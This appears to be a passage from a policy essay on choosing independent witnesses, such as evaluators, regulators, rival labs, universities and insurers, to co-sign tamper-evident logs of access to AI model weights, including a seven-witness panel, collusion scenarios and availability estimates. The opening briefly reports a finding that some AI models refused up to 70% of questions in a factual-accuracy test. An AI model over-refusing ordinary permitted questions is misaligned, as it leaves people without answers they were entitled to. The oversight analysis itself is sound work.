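In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily than its own models. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. The exercise showed that competitors can publish unflattering findings about each other without a public dispute.

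It was a single exercise with an agreed scope, on models that any customer could use. The same month, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, although Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. A witness would have to keep signing for years, even during such disputes.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has had an information-sharing agreement since 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members could use this channel to circulate refused heads. The Forum shouldn't run a witness itself because its members fund it, so readers would have to count its key as belonging to all of them.

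### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. More than 100 people then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked that no AI developer own or govern an evaluator, that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess, and that no payment depend on their findings. These would also be good conditions for anyone who serves as a witness for an audit log.

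Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, is hard to class as a regulator, rival developer or other outsider. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group when Anthropic named it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more independent. In October, the company began giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's members may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require them to remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). Evaluators on the lowest of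 Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, mentioned earlier, followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of firms but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the main terms:

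- the pilot lasts six weeks
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and provides the devices they use on site
- OpenAI pays for computing power but pays Transluce no fee
- OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the published report
- the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full version.

Two of these terms would prevent an evaluator from serving as a witness. Six weeks is far too short, and a key on a device that the developer supplies is no better than one on a director's company laptop. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, but it still lasts only four months. An evaluator could run a witness only from its own premises, under a separate contract that continued after its people had left the developer's offices.

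The limits on publication would matter less. Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Two conflicting heads would need no further confirmation because the operator has signed both. The witness contract should still specify that signed heads are not confidential, in case the developer claims a right to redact them.

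Evaluators who served as witnesses would also depend less on tips from staff, because they would get a new log head every hour whether or not anybody at the developer was willing to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Under Apollo's terms, evaluators approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

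Embedded evaluators are more useful as monitors than as witnesses. If the developer agreed, a team with access like METR's could read the log entries and compare them with the storage system's records, which a witness can't do.

Some evaluators could also lose their independence if a developer bought them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If a developer bought a witness to its own log, readers would have to replace that witness at once.

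### Universities and non-profits

A university could serve as a witness, since it can keep a machine running for decades and its professors are hard to dismiss when they report an unwelcome finding. Universities have long hosted free internet services, such as download sites for open-source software. But these services often depend on one enthusiast, and a witness run that way could fail unnoticed when that person leaves. The central computing department should therefore run the witness, with a named deputy and a budget.

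Funding is the other concern. In 2025 OpenAI launched a programme worth $50 million in grants, computing power and software access for 15 research institutions. Such support doesn't necessarily compromise a university, but readers should know about it before they add the university's key.

Non-profits depend on their donors in the same way, though some have a lot of relevant experience. The Internet Security Research Group, which issues free web certificates through Let's Encrypt, also runs certificate logs. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could afford to run a witness. But it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A witness should therefore keep its signing key in a hardware device that never releases it.

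### Cloud providers, insurers and public networks

Cloud providers have the secure data centres and overnight staff to run a witness. But the provider that stores the weights has administrators who might be able to copy them, so it is also a suspect. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. A cloud provider would help more by giving the auditor its own record of who read the weight files.

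An insurer that covers the theft of model weights has a strong reason to want an accurate log, because it loses money when a theft happens. But it also saves money by rejecting claims, so it might treat every missed signature as a breach of the policy. Insurance contracts also often last only a year. An insurer is therefore better suited to reading the log than to witnessing it. It could make cover conditional on a valid quorum, and a developer that lost its cover would feel the loss immediately.

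Transparency.dev describes its witnesses as suitable for almost any log, so a public witness network could serve a private log without special software. The developer wouldn't be paying the witness operators, so it couldn't pressure them by threatening to withhold payment. But it also couldn't insist on weekend repairs, and the public lists of logs would reveal its log's name and public key.

Google is also an AI developer, so for another developer's weight-access log, readers should count the 15 ArmoredWitness devices and Google's own test witnesses together as one rival. For Google's own log, these witnesses would count as the operator.

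### A panel of seven

Suppose the readers of an American developer's log choose seven witnesses and require five signatures:

| Witness | Country | Who could put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee's technical adviser | United States | The committee |
| Audit firm with no other work for the developer | Canada | The developer, which pays it |
| UK AI Security Institute | United Kingdom | British ministers |
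| EU AI Office | Belgium | The European Commission |
| Rival developer 1 | United States | The American government |
| Rival developer 2 | France | The French government |
| University | Switzerland | Its donors |

By the counting rule, this panel withstands any two colluders but not three. It has 35 possible trios, but few have an obvious reason to work together. These seem the likeliest, although the ranking is a judgement:

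| Trio | Why they might collude | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's adviser, audit firm, university | All three may receive the developer's money | Choose a university with no grants from the developer, and pay the others in advance |
| Committee's adviser and both rivals | The same intruder has robbed all three companies, and none wants the public to know | Choose rivals whose own logs this developer doesn't witness |
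| Both public bodies and the audit firm | Allied governments want to hide a secret copy, and a court order binds the auditor | Replace one public body with one from a country that shares less intelligence |

The adviser, audit firm and university come first because the developer could approach each of them separately, without telling the others.

The choice of countries matters as much as the choice of institutions. If the audit firm, both rivals and the university were all American, one government could reach five of the seven witnesses, including the committee's adviser.

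The auditor can also require six signatures while the storage system accepts five. Showing them conflicting trees would then require four colluding witnesses, but the auditor would have to wait whenever two witnesses were absent.

If each of the seven witnesses is online 99% of the time and their failures are unrelated, the log will lack the five signatures it needs for less than 20 minutes a year. At 95%, it will lack them for about 33 hours. If both rivals withdrew after a dispute, the log would need all five remaining witnesses to sign, and even at 99% it would lack a quorum for about 18 days a year. The readers should therefore have a replacement ready before they invite rivals to join.

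### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Independent of the operator? | Able to guard a key and answer hourly? | Free and willing to report? | Risk from what it learns | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single director | No | Poorly | Mainly to the board | Low | Reader |
| Board committee with its own adviser | Partly | Yes | To the board and auditor | Low | Witness |
| Audit firm | Partly, because the client pays | Yes | If the contract allows it | Low, unless it serves rivals too | Witness, if it has no other work for the developer |
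| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, but not of ministers | Yes, on a separate machine | Yes, unless ministers object | Low | Witness |
| US centre | Yes, but not of the White House | Yes, with more staff | Uncertain | Low | Witness |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Probably | Yes, and it can impose fines | Low, though a home government may object | Witness and reader |
| Rival developer | Yes, unless they witness each other's logs | Yes | Yes, but may trade silence | High | Witness, in a minority |
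| Embedded evaluator | Partly | Only on its own equipment | Within agreed limits | Low | Monitor |
| University | Depends on its grants | With paid staff | Yes | Low | Witness |
| Non-profit | Depends on its donors | Some can | Yes | Low | Witness |
| Cloud provider | No, if it hosts the weights or owns a stake | Yes | Limited by customer contracts | High, if it also develops AI | Source of a second access record |
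| Insurer | Mostly | It would have to hire somebody | Yes, perhaps too readily | Could affect premiums | Reader that sets conditions |
| Public witness network | Yes, except for Google's log | Best effort only | Yes, but has no duty to | Reveals that the log exists | Extra witness |
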